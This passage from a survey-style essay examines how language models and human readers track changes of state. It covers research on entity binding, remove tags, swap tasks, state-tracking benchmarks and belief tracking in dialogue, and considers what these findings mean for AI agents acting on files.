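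Each move in the grid changes the agent's position, but the obstacles stay where they are, so nothing the agent has learned about them becomes false. Tracking these changes is much easier than tracking edits to files.

*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains linear probes at every step of an agent's run to distinguish success from failure, which an agent might register without representing any particular object. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) uses a quiz instead of probes. After acting in an environment, an agent answers questions about matters such as where things are and which key fits which lock. Agents with added memory systems often did no better on the quiz than agents that kept only the transcript, possibly because the memory systems lost details. Neither study probes for a change the agent has just made to something else, such as a lock it has put on a file.

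## Updating step by step or assembling the answer at the end

Suppose a text puts an apple in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1, and then continues "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1." A model that updates step by step would represent Box 1 as holding both fruits as soon as it read this sentence. A model that assembles the answer at the end would wait until it reached the words "Box 1 contains the", and then gather the information relevant to Box 1 from the text. Both would answer "apple and peach", so the answer can't show which method the model used.

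The difference matters for agents because a model can assemble the answer at the end only if the earlier text is still in its context and something prompts the model to search it. An agent usually has its transcript, but nobody asks it about the state of the world before it acts.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues looked inside models to see whether the models update step by step as changes are narrated or assemble the answer at the end. They concluded that the models rely on assembling it at the end. This account extends earlier findings about how a model looks up a fact that never changes.

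### How a model looks up a fact

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to know that Bob goes with Thailand. Its weights can't contain this, because the pairing is new. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model marks both members of a pair with a matching tag, which amounts to "pair 0" or "pair 1". The activations at a name or a country are roughly a sum,

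Γ(e, k) = f(e) + b(k),

where f(e) represents the name or country itself and b(k) is the tag of pair k. Asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

They tested this by swapping the tags. They averaged over many texts to find the difference between the two tags, then added it to the activations of one country and subtracted it from those of the other. The accuracy of a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because when asked about one person it answered with the other person's city. When they also swapped the people's tags, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors had almost no effect.

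Language models look up earlier information using attention heads. Each layer has many of these units, and each one selects some earlier positions and copies information from them. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the heads that Llama-7B uses when a text lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Acting alone, 72 heads did as well as the whole model, at 66% (chance is 14%). Some of them collect information about the clause where Box F first appears. Others carry it to the last word of the text, where a final group uses it to find the object's name and copy it. Patching showed that the information carried to the last word is mostly the object's place in the list, such as "the object in the first clause", and that the model retrieves the name, such as "apple", only after that.

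Much larger models do something similar. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. It describes a mechanism called a lookback. While reading, the model stores an address next to a piece of information, and when a question comes, it builds a matching pointer that leads attention back to the address. In one example, the right answer was "coffee" and the other drink was beer. The researchers copied activations at the last token from a second story, with the characters in the opposite order and "tea" as the answer. Copying layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B changed the answer to "beer", so at that stage the model had the drink's place in the order but not yet the drink. Copying layers after 56 changed the answer to "tea".

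They also suggest that a model would learn to do this because it reads a story without knowing what the question will be. It can't prepare every answer, but it can store addresses that work for many questions. This is also a reason to expect late assembly in general.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested models on lists of twenty entries that each link three things. They found that order tags work well at the beginning and end of these lists but are hard to tell from their neighbours in the middle, where they accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour. All nine models tested, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, also used other methods, such as searching for the queried word itself. A directory listing of twenty files, with a size and a date for each, has the same structure as these lists.

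### Four hypotheses

None of these lookups involves anything that changes. Tang and colleagues studied change with Kim and Schuster's seven-box task, which has put, remove and move operations. They compared four hypotheses in Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. The first two concern what happens as the model reads the text, and the other two what happens in its layers at the end.

| Hypothesis | What the model does | What probes should find |
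|---|---|---|
| H1 | Updates all the boxes as it reads | The contents of every box, whichever box the question names |
| H2 | Gathers information about one box once the question names it | The contents of that box only |
| H3 | Works through the changes to that box in order, layer by layer | Earlier contents in earlier layers |
| H4 | Combines the changes in parallel | Earlier and final contents in about the same layers |

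To decide between H1 and H2, the researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". For each of 100 possible objects, a global probe predicted which box the object was in, if any. A local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the question, and a third predicted whether the text mentioned the object at all. Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given text, so they reported accuracy on mentioned objects separately.

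On those objects, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B scored below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes scored nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The third kind of probe also did well, so the model represented which objects the text mentioned but had not grouped them by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, and Tang and colleagues concluded that the results favoured H2.

The score of 0.9 is inflated because most mentioned objects are not in the queried box, so a probe can score well by predicting "no". The local probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their predictions that an object was in the box were correct. The global probes also had the harder task, because each had to learn eight possible answers about one object from about 5,000 sentences, most of which never mention it.

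A running update might also store the new contents of Box 1 wherever an operation mentions Box 1, rather than collect all the boxes in one place. Tang and colleagues probed those mentions too, but the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of their positive answers were correct. However, they checked only the last layer, whose activations mostly serve to predict the next word, so they could have missed a running update in the middle layers.

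To test H3 and H4, Tang and colleagues trained probes to read what a box had held before each of several changes. If the model replayed the changes in order, the older contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Instead, the probes could read old and final contents in about the same layers, but were less accurate for the old ones. This would be expected if a probe for the old contents picks up only what they share with the final ones. The result supports H4 and differs from what others have found in small models trained to follow permutations. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the wording, since each operation names the objects it affects and the model has little need to replay the sequence.

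### Putting, removing and moving

If the model never updates the boxes, it must account for the operations in some other way. When the text puts an object into a box, the model gives the object an order tag and finds it later by a lookup, as it does for objects that were there from the start. Different heads do the early steps for the two kinds of object, but the same directions in the activations carry the position. The model doesn't combine the lookups well. After a single put operation, CodeLlama-13B's first word was right 91% of the time, but it gave the full contents only 19% of the time. It usually listed only the original objects or only the added one.

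Removal is harder to explain, because the model has to leave something out. Tang and colleagues compared how highly the model ranked an object as the next word with and without a sentence saying it had been removed. Removing an object from the queried box lowered its rank relative to the other objects, as it should. Removing it from a different box also lowered its rank, but by less. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they checked showed this.

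They then trained probes to tell whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could read the removal both at "jar" and at "2". To find out which of these the model uses, the researchers erased the information. If W is the probe's table of weights and h the activations, they replaced h with the nearest h' for which

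W h' = 0,

so that nothing the probe could detect remained. When they did this at the object's name in an early layer, the removed object came back in the model's answers. When they did it at the box number, nothing happened. The model acts on a tag that marks the jar as removed, and the information that it was removed from Box 2 has no detectable effect.

Consider what this does to a text with two keys:

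"The key is in Box 0, and the coin and the key are in Box 3. Remove the key from Box 0. Box 3 contains the"

1. As the model reads the first sentence, order tags link one key to Box 0, and the coin and the other key to Box 3.
2. At "key" in the second sentence, the early layers add a remove tag. At "Box 0", the activations also register which box the removal concerns, but this doesn't reach the answer.
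3. At the final "the", the lookup for Box 3 leads to the coin and the key. The remove tag lowers the rank of the word "key", whichever box it belongs to.
4. The model answers "coin", although nobody has touched the key in Box 3.

The original box task could not reveal this because each object is in only one box. Once an object is removed, no box contains it, so suppressing it everywhere gives the right answer.

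A move combines the two operations. The object gets a remove tag, and its new box gets a tag that promotes it. Tang and colleagues could not trace how later layers use the remove tag, so it is unclear how the model balances the two.

### Three failures and a partial repair

If removal works this way, it should fail in situations that the original task never included. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations and measured how often the models wrongly left an object out of the answer. They then erased the remove tag in the failed cases, one layer at a time. The repair figures below are for the layer that worked best.

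| Situation | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't hold it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

Predicting failures from a mechanism and then finding them is much better evidence than a probe score. The failure rates alone don't show that the tag caused the omissions, because CodeLlama-13B often leaves objects out for other reasons, as it did after a single put. But erasing the tag brought back most of the missing objects in the first two situations, so the tag probably caused most of those omissions.

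The 84% is the least convincing of these figures. If the hat is in Box 3 and someone says to remove the hat from Box 0, a sensible listener might assume they meant Box 3. A model that then treats the hat as gone could be correcting the speaker's mistake. The texts with two identical objects don't have this ambiguity, and the 70B model still failed on about a quarter of them.

Erasing the tag did little for objects that the text removes and puts back. To get these right, the model has to know that the object was put back after it was removed, and erasing a tag doesn't supply that order. The 70B model's 50% means almost nothing, because that model failed in only about three of the 300 texts. A developer couldn't simply erase every remove tag, because objects that should stay removed would return too, so the repair is useful mainly for showing what causes the failures.

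### Does the conclusion hold up?

Tang and colleagues studied models that are bad at the task. When completing the sentence without any examples, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents between 1% and 23% of the time, depending on how often the box had changed, partly because it rarely recognised an empty box. Llama-3.1-70B managed 26% to 56%, or 57% to 91% with two worked examples in the prompt. For the experiments on single operations, the researchers kept only cases where the first word of the answer was right, but a model that seldom tracks the boxes still may not be the best one for studying how tracking works.

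Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied this with an easier task, three boxes and one swap, which three of their four Gemma and Llama models solved at least 99% of the time. They found that the model keeps the original pairs of box and object and redirects the lookup. If Box R holds a rabbit (tag 0), Box S holds a sock (tag 1), and the text swaps their contents, a question about Box R makes the model search for tag 1 instead of tag 0 and find the sock. A running update would instead give each box its new object as soon as the swap happened.

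To check when this happens, they copied activations from another run either at the full stop after the swap or at the point where the answer begins. Copying at the full stop had a limited effect, mostly on one box, whereas copying at the start of the answer had a stronger effect on all three. So the model records something about the swap when it reads it, but this record is closer to a note that two things have changed places than to a new list of contents. The remove tag is a similar note. In late assembly, the model still registers a change of state when it happens but puts off working out the result.

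Another worry is that the probes were linear. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) tested more flexible ones on stories in which people carry objects between rooms. If Mary picks up a football and walks to the garden, the football is in the garden, though no sentence mentions it there. Liu read Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of each sentence. A linear probe located 42% of the objects correctly, compared with 46% for a nonlinear probe that inferred who held each object and where that person was.

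Liu then used a decoder that kept its own record of the state and used the activations to decide how to revise it after each sentence. The decoder got 98% right, and 97% when it couldn't look at later sentences. The activations evidently encode clearly what each sentence has changed, but not where everything is afterwards, so the decoder had to do the tracking itself. As with the earlier probes, this test covered only some positions and layers, so the full state could still be encoded somewhere else.

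There is also evidence that models sometimes keep a running state. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count long rows of identical items. In six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, a linear probe could read the running count. Dai and Fan also replaced the activations of the last few items with those from another row, and the other row's count carried over. This edit should have barely affected a model that counted all the items only at the end, because most of the row was unchanged. The same edit on a history of moving objects also changed the state the model reported.

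*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives another example, using long sequences of symbols produced by a random process with hidden states. Predicting such a sequence well requires repeatedly revising an estimate of the current hidden state, and linear probes could read this estimate from the activations of ordinary language models.

These results may be compatible with those from the boxes. In the random sequences, the best prediction of each new symbol depends on the hidden state, and in Othello, which moves are legal depends on the board. In the box texts, hardly anything depends on the contents of Box 3 until the question about Box 3. A count of identical items can't be found by looking up one item, since none of them contains the total. Perhaps models keep a running state when they need it to predict what comes next, or when there is nothing to look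 up, and otherwise work out the answer only when the question comes. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, agents' logs are a mixed case, because a new directory listing depends on earlier moves but most tool output does not.

The models in the box experiments also had to answer immediately. If a model instead wrote out the boxes' contents after each operation, it would be updating step by step in its text, whether or not its activations did the same. Tang and colleagues suggest that such reasoning helps partly because information about which box a removal concerns fades as the text gets longer, and writing out intermediate results shortens the span of text over which the model has to retain it.

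The 13B model put back 38% of reintroduced objects, and the 70B model put back 99%. A larger model can evidently take the order of two operations into account, at least in short texts. Today's agents run on much more capable models, which could fail these tests far less often. The finding more likely to carry over to them is that a model can leave the result of a change uncomputed until it is needed.

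### When nobody asks

If late assembly always gave the right answers, it would be odd to deny that the model tracks the boxes. Kim and Schuster defined success in their task by the answers alone. People also work some things out only when they need them, like the readers who added a hammer to a story when they recalled it. Late assembly even has an advantage over running updates, where one mistake can make everything that builds on it wrong. A model that goes back to the original text for each question can still get the next answer right after a mistake.

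But the models' answers were right only for some histories. Suppressing a removed object everywhere works as long as every object is unique. Many projects contain several files called `config.yaml`, and an agent that deletes one might then act as if the others were gone too. The operations in the box task somewhat resemble an agent's log, since they are commands whose results the text never states, but they are still narrated changes. The model didn't choose them and received no tool output, so how often agents make this mistake with their own deletions is unknown.

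An agent also doesn't need an explicit question when its command serves as one. After typing `open`, the model must produce a path, much as it must produce an object after "Box 1 contains the", and it can look up the answer at that point.

Other commands depend on facts that don't appear in them. Suppose an agent moves `report.txt` into the empty folder `archive`, and fifty turns later has to delete the folders that are no longer needed. An old listing in its context shows `archive` as empty. The agent can type `rm -r archive` without working out what the folder contains, so a model that works out a folder's contents only on demand could delete the report without having represented where it was. A model that updated its representation after each action would have the information that the folder is no longer empty, though it might still fail to use it. Either kind of model can avoid the mistake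 by listing the folder before deleting it.

A test that asks agents about the state may therefore make them look safer than they are. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found that the state they could read out from agents without written reasoning was a limited guide to what those agents did. The quiz in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* has the same weakness when used to judge safety, because it prompts the agent to consider a question that it wasn't asked when it acted. An agent could correctly answer that the report is in `archive`, yet delete that folder if it isn't quizzed first.

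## What each change costs people and models

Jumps in time slowed Zwaan's readers as well as making earlier events less accessible to them. Zwaan (2013) reports that people took longer to read about events that happened "an hour later" than "a moment later", and that they connected events an hour apart less strongly in long-term memory. The extra reading time is an update cost if readers spend it revising their situation model. An update cost is the extra time, error or computation that a change of state causes.

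A language model doesn't slow down at sentences that describe a change, so any difficulty in keeping track of the change has to appear in its answers or in the reasoning it writes out. Researchers have mostly measured this difficulty using changes described in a text, rather than changes that an agent makes itself.

### Which changes slow readers down

Campos-Rojas and Ibáñez-Orellana (2025), in *Tracking the Impact of Age and Dimensional Shifts on Situation Model Updating*, recorded the eye movements of 82 Chilean adults reading stories of about 90 sentences. Some sentences moved the story to a new place, some turned to a different character, and others did neither. People spent more total time looking at sentences that changed the place or the character. The estimated increases were similar, at 0.55 for place and 0.49 for character on a logarithmic scale. The first pass over these sentences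 took no longer than usual, so the extra time came from rereading.

The effect may not be very robust. Sentences with a change were also longer (about 97 characters versus 76), so the researchers had to correct for length statistically. The stories came from a study by Bailey and Zacks, who had found no significant slowdown when people read them one sentence at a time.

It is also unclear which kind of change is hardest to keep track of. Rich and Taylor (2000), in *Not all narrative shifts function equally*, concluded from three experiments that readers are more likely to organise events by character than by time or location. But there is no obvious way to match the size of different kinds of change, such as a move to the next room and the arrival of a stranger.

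Reading time also depends on how expected a change is. *Predicting Individual Action Switching in Covert and Continuous Interactive Tasks* (Radvansky, D'Mello and colleagues, 2016) mentions a study in which people read a whole novel and sometimes sped up at the start of a new event, apparently because the text had prepared them for it. An agent's own changes are highly expected, since the agent chose them. Even a person might update their understanding of the situation after such a change without slowing down.

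### People and models on the same stories

Drożdż and Heilbron's *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* tested people and models on the same short stories about someone tidying a room. In the simplest stories, the character puts one object in one place, and in the hardest that people read, she moves three objects among three places. The 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer a question about where an object ended up.

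On open questions, people's accuracy fell from 87.2% for the simplest stories to 65.0% for the hardest. When they chose between two answers, it fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no reliable difference.

The harder stories have more objects and places as well as more moves, so this doesn't really isolate the effect of each change. In the printed examples of the hardest level, the object asked about moves only once, and that move seems to be harder to remember when more is going on around it. People also got about one in eight open questions wrong when there was only one object and it stayed where the character first put it, so some of their errors were probably lapses of attention.

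Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) stayed near 100% accuracy at every level, including a fifth level with four objects and four places. They clearly did better than people, but the people had to answer from memory after the story left the screen, while the models still had the text in their context.

The smaller models included the Pythia family, whose models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers compared the probability each model gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation of the story. In the correct one, the character later picks up the object from where she left it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% for the smallest model to 89.6% for the largest, and reached the human level at 410 million parameters. But on open questions, the Pythia models did no better than chance.

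Drożdż and Heilbron think the smaller models can track the objects but are bad at answering questions. In another family, OLMo 2, training to follow instructions raised accuracy on open questions by up to 52.4 percentage points but did not make the models better at choosing between continuations. The continuation test may also be too easy. In several of the printed examples, the incorrect continuation has the character pick up the object from a place the story never mentioned, so a model that just prefers words it has seen would tend to get these right. Replacing the objects with invented words changed accuracy by less than three points, so the models did not rely on knowing where keys or books usually go.

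### Finding the last move

In all the printed stories, the right answer is the last place where the character put the object. A model can therefore find the last sentence that moves the object, copy the destination, and ignore everything else.

Kim and Schuster's box task does not allow this, because it asks for the full contents of a box, which can depend on many moves. This could explain much of why the box task seemed to require billions of parameters when 410 million were enough for the stories. Drożdż and Heilbron instead emphasise that the box task reads like a program. Their stories differ from it in style, question and scoring, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference matters. Asking "Which box is the apple in?" about the original box texts would help to separate the effects of these differences.

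Some evidence suggests that the type of change matters even when the tasks are similar in style. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tests models on three tasks with up to ten changes. In Lights, pressing a switch turns the lights in certain rooms on or off, so whether a room is lit depends only on the last press that affected it. In HandSwap, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and pairs of them trade what they hold. In LinearWorld, people standing in a line swap places. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 70B with and without an instruction to reason in writing.

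| Number of changes | Lights | Lights, with reasoning | HandSwap | HandSwap, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 58% | 72% |
| 5 | 88% | 98% | 32% | 82% |
| 10 | 68% | 98% | 24% | 62% |

Guessing gives about 50% in Lights and 33% in HandSwap. Each accuracy figure comes from only 50 sequences, so small differences mean little. But without written reasoning, the model was no better than chance after five swaps in HandSwap, while it still did well after five switch presses in Lights.

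The command `x = 4` gives the new value of `x`, but you have to know `y` to work out the result of `x = y`. Many of an agent's commands are like `x = 4`. For example, `mv report.txt archive` names both the file and its destination. But if an agent renames the folder `drafts` to `old` and then renames `new` to `drafts`, it changes the paths of all the files in both folders without naming any of them.

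### Three cups

Suppose a coin is under the left cup, a key is under the middle one and a ring is under the right one. Someone makes four swaps.

| Swap | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coin | key | ring |
| Left and middle | key | coin | ring |
| Middle and right | key | ring | coin |
| Left and right | coin | ring | key |
| Left and middle | ring | coin | key |

None of the swaps mentions the coin, so searching for its last mention turns up only its starting position. The obvious method is to go through the rows in order, using each one to work out the next. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has a fixed number of layers. If each layer handled one swap, the model would run out of layers on a long enough sequence.

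A shortcut is to combine swaps, which can be done without knowing what is under the cups. Together, the first two swaps move whatever is on the left to the right, the middle to the left and the right to the middle. The last two swaps happen to have the same combined effect. Applying that effect twice moves the coin from the left to the right and then to the middle, as in the table.

With this method, a model could combine neighbouring swaps in one layer, neighbouring pairs in the next, and so on. Combining n swaps takes about log₂ n rounds, which is 2 for four swaps and 10 for a thousand. The task therefore needs fewer sequential rounds than it appears to, but that number still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays fixed.

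Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the text. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes differ, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no such transformer can track five objects through sequences of every length.

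This argument doesn't apply to three cups, because a fixed number of layers is in principle enough to track them. The theory therefore can't explain why Llama 3 70B failed at HandSwap, which has only three objects. More likely, the model had never learned a reliable procedure for swaps. The theory also can't predict the length at which a particular model will fail with five objects. Several dozen layers could be enough for the ten rounds that a thousand swaps require.

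### What trained models do

Models can learn the shortcut if researchers train them on the task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the arrangement of a set of objects after each of a series of rearrangements. If a model worked through the sequence in order, a probe of its activations should be able to read the arrangement at one more step with each further layer. If the model combined neighbouring rearrangements, the number of readable steps should double with each layer.

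The models consistently learned one of two procedures, and neither was step-by-step simulation. One is the grouping method, in which the activations at position t after l layers hold the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1),

where the dot means "followed by". The other procedure begins with parity, that is, whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Four swaps of three cups can lead to only three of the six possible arrangements, so parity rules out half of the answers, and grouping then picks one of the rest. Models seem to find this version harder to carry out reliably, and it sometimes made them worse on long sequences. Which of the two a model learned depended largely on chance, though Li, Guo and Andreas could steer it with an intermediate training task.

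These models reported the arrangement after each swap without updating it one swap at a time. Their middle layers stored the combined effect of a series of swaps rather than what was under each cup. Oh and Demberg found somewhat similar records of swaps in ordinary models. But Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models specifically to report every intermediate arrangement, so a model trained on ordinary text may work differently.

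### Writing out the steps

Written reasoning gives a model more steps. Once the model has written "key, coin, ring" after the first swap, it runs through all its layers again for each new token and needs to apply only one more swap to get the next line. According to Rezaee and colleagues, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) showed that transformers can in theory solve inherently serial problems this way if they can write enough.

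In HandSwap, Llama 3 70B's accuracy after five swaps rose from 32% to 82% when it wrote out its reasoning, but after ten swaps it was still only 62%. Extra steps also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error, it will get ten steps right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 90% at every length in all three tasks, even without an instruction to reason. But its responses grew longer as the number of changes increased, both without the instruction (correlation 0.85) and with it (0.91). It was apparently writing out steps even without being told to reason, so its scores don't show how well it could do without them.

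The number of changes alone is a poor guide to how many steps a model needs. In a variant of LinearWorld, people moved a given number of units left or right instead of swapping places, and models that reasoned in writing did better. These models added up all of one person's moves without following anyone else.

Agents can also avoid tracking long chains of changes themselves. If an agent lists a directory again, it only has to account for changes made since that listing. It can also write a short program to do the tracking.

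### Longer sequences and actions that never happened

Accuracy falls much more on other benchmarks. *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, up to the generation of GPT-4o, on stories about people who move around and pick up objects. GPT-4o answered 74.2% of questions correctly after 3 to 5 actions, 52.4% after 9 to 12, and 35.1% after 18 to 25. People scored 97.3% at the easiest of the benchmark's five levels and 86.7% at the hardest.

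The same model was almost perfect after ten swaps, so it seems odd that it was right only half the time after about ten of these actions. The benchmark, MCST, also asks models to count objects and give positions on a grid, so many of the models' errors may have little to do with the number of updates. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its overall score only from 54.2% to 58.1%, which suggests that a lack of serial steps was not its main problem.

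Some sentences in MCST describe actions that don't happen, such as "Emma does not place the pen on the shelf", and should leave the state unchanged. On matched stories, adding such sentences reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 72.4% to 49.3%, and four other models also lost 23 to 24 points. Models treated a negated action as if it had happened in 47% of their errors, while people overlooked a negation in 11% of theirs. Telling GPT-4o in the prompt to ignore negated actions raised its overall score to only 59.3%. The losses are surprisingly similar for five models of quite different ability, so the result needs replication.

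An agent could make the same mistake with failed commands and abandoned plans in its record. But a failed command usually produces an error message, which is probably harder to overlook than the word "not".

The best evidence on current models comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026). Its benchmark, StateBench, separates four kinds of change and allows sequences of up to about 64,000 changes.

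| Kind of change | Example | Frontier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A value set once | `let x = 4` | Do well |
| A value set again | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Do well |
| A value that depends on its old value | `x = x + 5` | Get much worse as the sequence grows |
| A value that depends on another variable | `x = y`, or a swap | Get much worse as the sequence grows |

On the hardest problems, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. So the difference between Lights and HandSwap remains with better models, but it now appears on harder problems. The open models in the study also got noticeably worse at finding the latest value when values could change more than once.

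Unlike transformers, some newer models include recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size table of numbers from token to token and revise it each time, much as readers do in M(n) = U(M(n−1), c(n)). When the researchers trained small models directly on StateBench, those with recurrent layers handled every kind of change except the last on much longer sequences than they had trained on. Transformers could not do this even for values set once. But the open pretrained models failed completely at the hardest kind of change, whether or not they had recurrent layers. Recurrent layers make running updates possible, but evidently a model that has them won't necessarily learn to make those updates from ordinary text.

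### Comparing the costs

Reading time, errors and written tokens measure different things. A reader spends extra time at the sentence that reports a change, even if nobody asks about it. An error appears only when someone asks, and it could have arisen either at the change or at the question. In HandSwap and Lights, the models wrote their reasoning after the question, so its length reflects the work of assembling an answer late, not the work of keeping up with the changes.

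Using more time or tokens can also reduce errors. With unlimited time, the people in Drożdż and Heilbron's experiment might have read more slowly and made fewer mistakes. Llama 3 70B got 32% or 82% right after five swaps, depending on whether it was told to reason in writing. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how much time or how many tokens were allowed.

Milliseconds can't be converted into tokens, but we can compare which changes are hard for people and which are hard for models. So far, these often differ. People are less accurate on the tidying stories when there are more objects and places, but the 70-billion-parameter models are not. Negated actions seem to be much harder for models than for people.

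For an agent, the closest equivalent of reading time is probably the unprompted reasoning it writes between a tool's reply and its next action. If the replies are similar in length and the agent writes more after an action that changes the state than after one that only looks something up, the extra reasoning could come from keeping track of the change. The agent might also be planning its next step, so a good test would need to keep the next decision the same. Finding no difference wouldn't show that the agent had failed to track the change, because a single expected change may need no written reasoning.

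## Keeping track of a conversation

A conversation also has a state, which consists of the things the speakers have introduced, what they have agreed or corrected, and what each of them knows. If a user asks an agent to book a table for six and later mentions that two guests have cancelled, the agent needs a table for four, although the request for six is still in the conversation. This change is external, but the agent doesn't have to check for it because the user reports it.

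The agent's messages are actions too. When it writes "I'll call this draft Plan A", both it and the user can use the name from then on. If it promises not to touch the database, the user may decide not to make a backup. These messages change what the agent and the user can assume, even though no file changes, so they count as the agent's own changes.

### What a sentence introduces

The simplest thing to track is whether the conversation has introduced something at all. After "Michael baked a cake", a speaker can continue with "It was delicious", because the first sentence introduced a cake, which linguists call a discourse entity. "I doubt Michael baked a cake" mentions a cake but doesn't introduce one, so "It was delicious" makes little sense after it. Schuster and Linzen tested language models on sentences like these in 2022 and found that even GPT-3 did not handle them consistently. An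 agent has to make the same distinction when a user writes "I doubt we have a backup", which mentions a backup without establishing that one exists.

### Small changes to a dialogue

*PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice small changes of wording that alter the situation. It started from 77 dialogues about things like who left which fruit where. In one, a speaker asks "Did you leave oranges in the garage?" and the other replies "I left the watermelons there", which implies that the oranges are not there.

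The researchers altered the dialogues in seven ways. For example, they swapped the oranges and the watermelons, turned "he didn't" into "he did", and replaced "all" with "some". They made 500 dialogues by hand and another 2,114 with the help of GPT-4 and fixed rules. GPT-3.5 and nine open models with 0.5 to 16 billion parameters answered a yes-or-no question about each dialogue.

The main score, robust accuracy, requires a correct answer for the original dialogue and every altered version. On the handmade set, the best models (Phi-3.5-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1) reached 49%, and GPT-3.5 reached 43%.

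This result looks worse than it is. Phi-3.5-mini answered 78.6% of the original questions and 74.1% of the altered ones correctly, so altering the questions lowered its accuracy only slightly. A model that is right 75% of the time on each of five independent questions will get all five right only 24% of the time. Some of the small models were also strongly biased toward one answer. The smallest Llama got 96% of the questions right when the answer was "no" and 11% when it was "yes".

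The models also read each version from scratch, so the test measures whether they understand a dialogue, not whether they revise that understanding. In a smaller experiment, Vashistha and colleagues cut 15 dialogues off at different points and asked about the people and things mentioned so far. GPT-3.5 got 86% right and Llama 3.1 got 85%, so even these older models could recall most of what the speakers had mentioned.

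### What each speaker believes

People who work together also need to know what their partner believes, which may differ from what is true. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, used recordings of pairs of people doing a search task. The searcher walked through a building while the director gave instructions over an audio link. The director's map was partly wrong, so the two could hold different beliefs about what was in a room.

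OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemma read transcripts of six of these dialogues, with 1,142 utterances in total. After each utterance, they noted any change in what each speaker believed, wanted or had agreed to do, and in what each thought the other believed. Two people did the same from the transcripts. The reference answers came from people who could also watch a video of the search.

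The models often added beliefs that the reference did not support. For instance, when the searcher said only "yes", Gemma added a belief about whether the searcher knew where a platform and a cubicle were. When the director hesitated with an "uh" while describing a room, o3-mini gave the director a new goal. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz report that errors clustered around spatial descriptions and hesitations like this one.

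The totals are much less reliable. Gemma and o3-mini each had 1,265 discrepancies with the reference, people had 1,578, and Claude had 3,398. But each model judged its own notes, and Claude judged the people's. When the researchers checked one dialogue by hand, 88% of the errors attributed to o3-mini were real, compared with 52% of those attributed to people. So we can't conclude from this study whether models or people are better at this. The models also only observed the conversations and made no promises of their own, so the study tested whether they could track changes described to them, not changes they caused.

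### Revising, holding and ignoring

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models revise their beliefs when the evidence changes, keep them when it doesn't, and ignore remarks that are not evidence. They call this contextual belief management.

In one task, the model gets a list of possible rules. Each turn then presents three numbers and says whether they satisfy a hidden rule. The model has to name every rule that is still possible:

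B(t) = {h in H : h fits e(1), ..., e(t)},

where H is the full list of rules and e(i) is the evidence from turn i.

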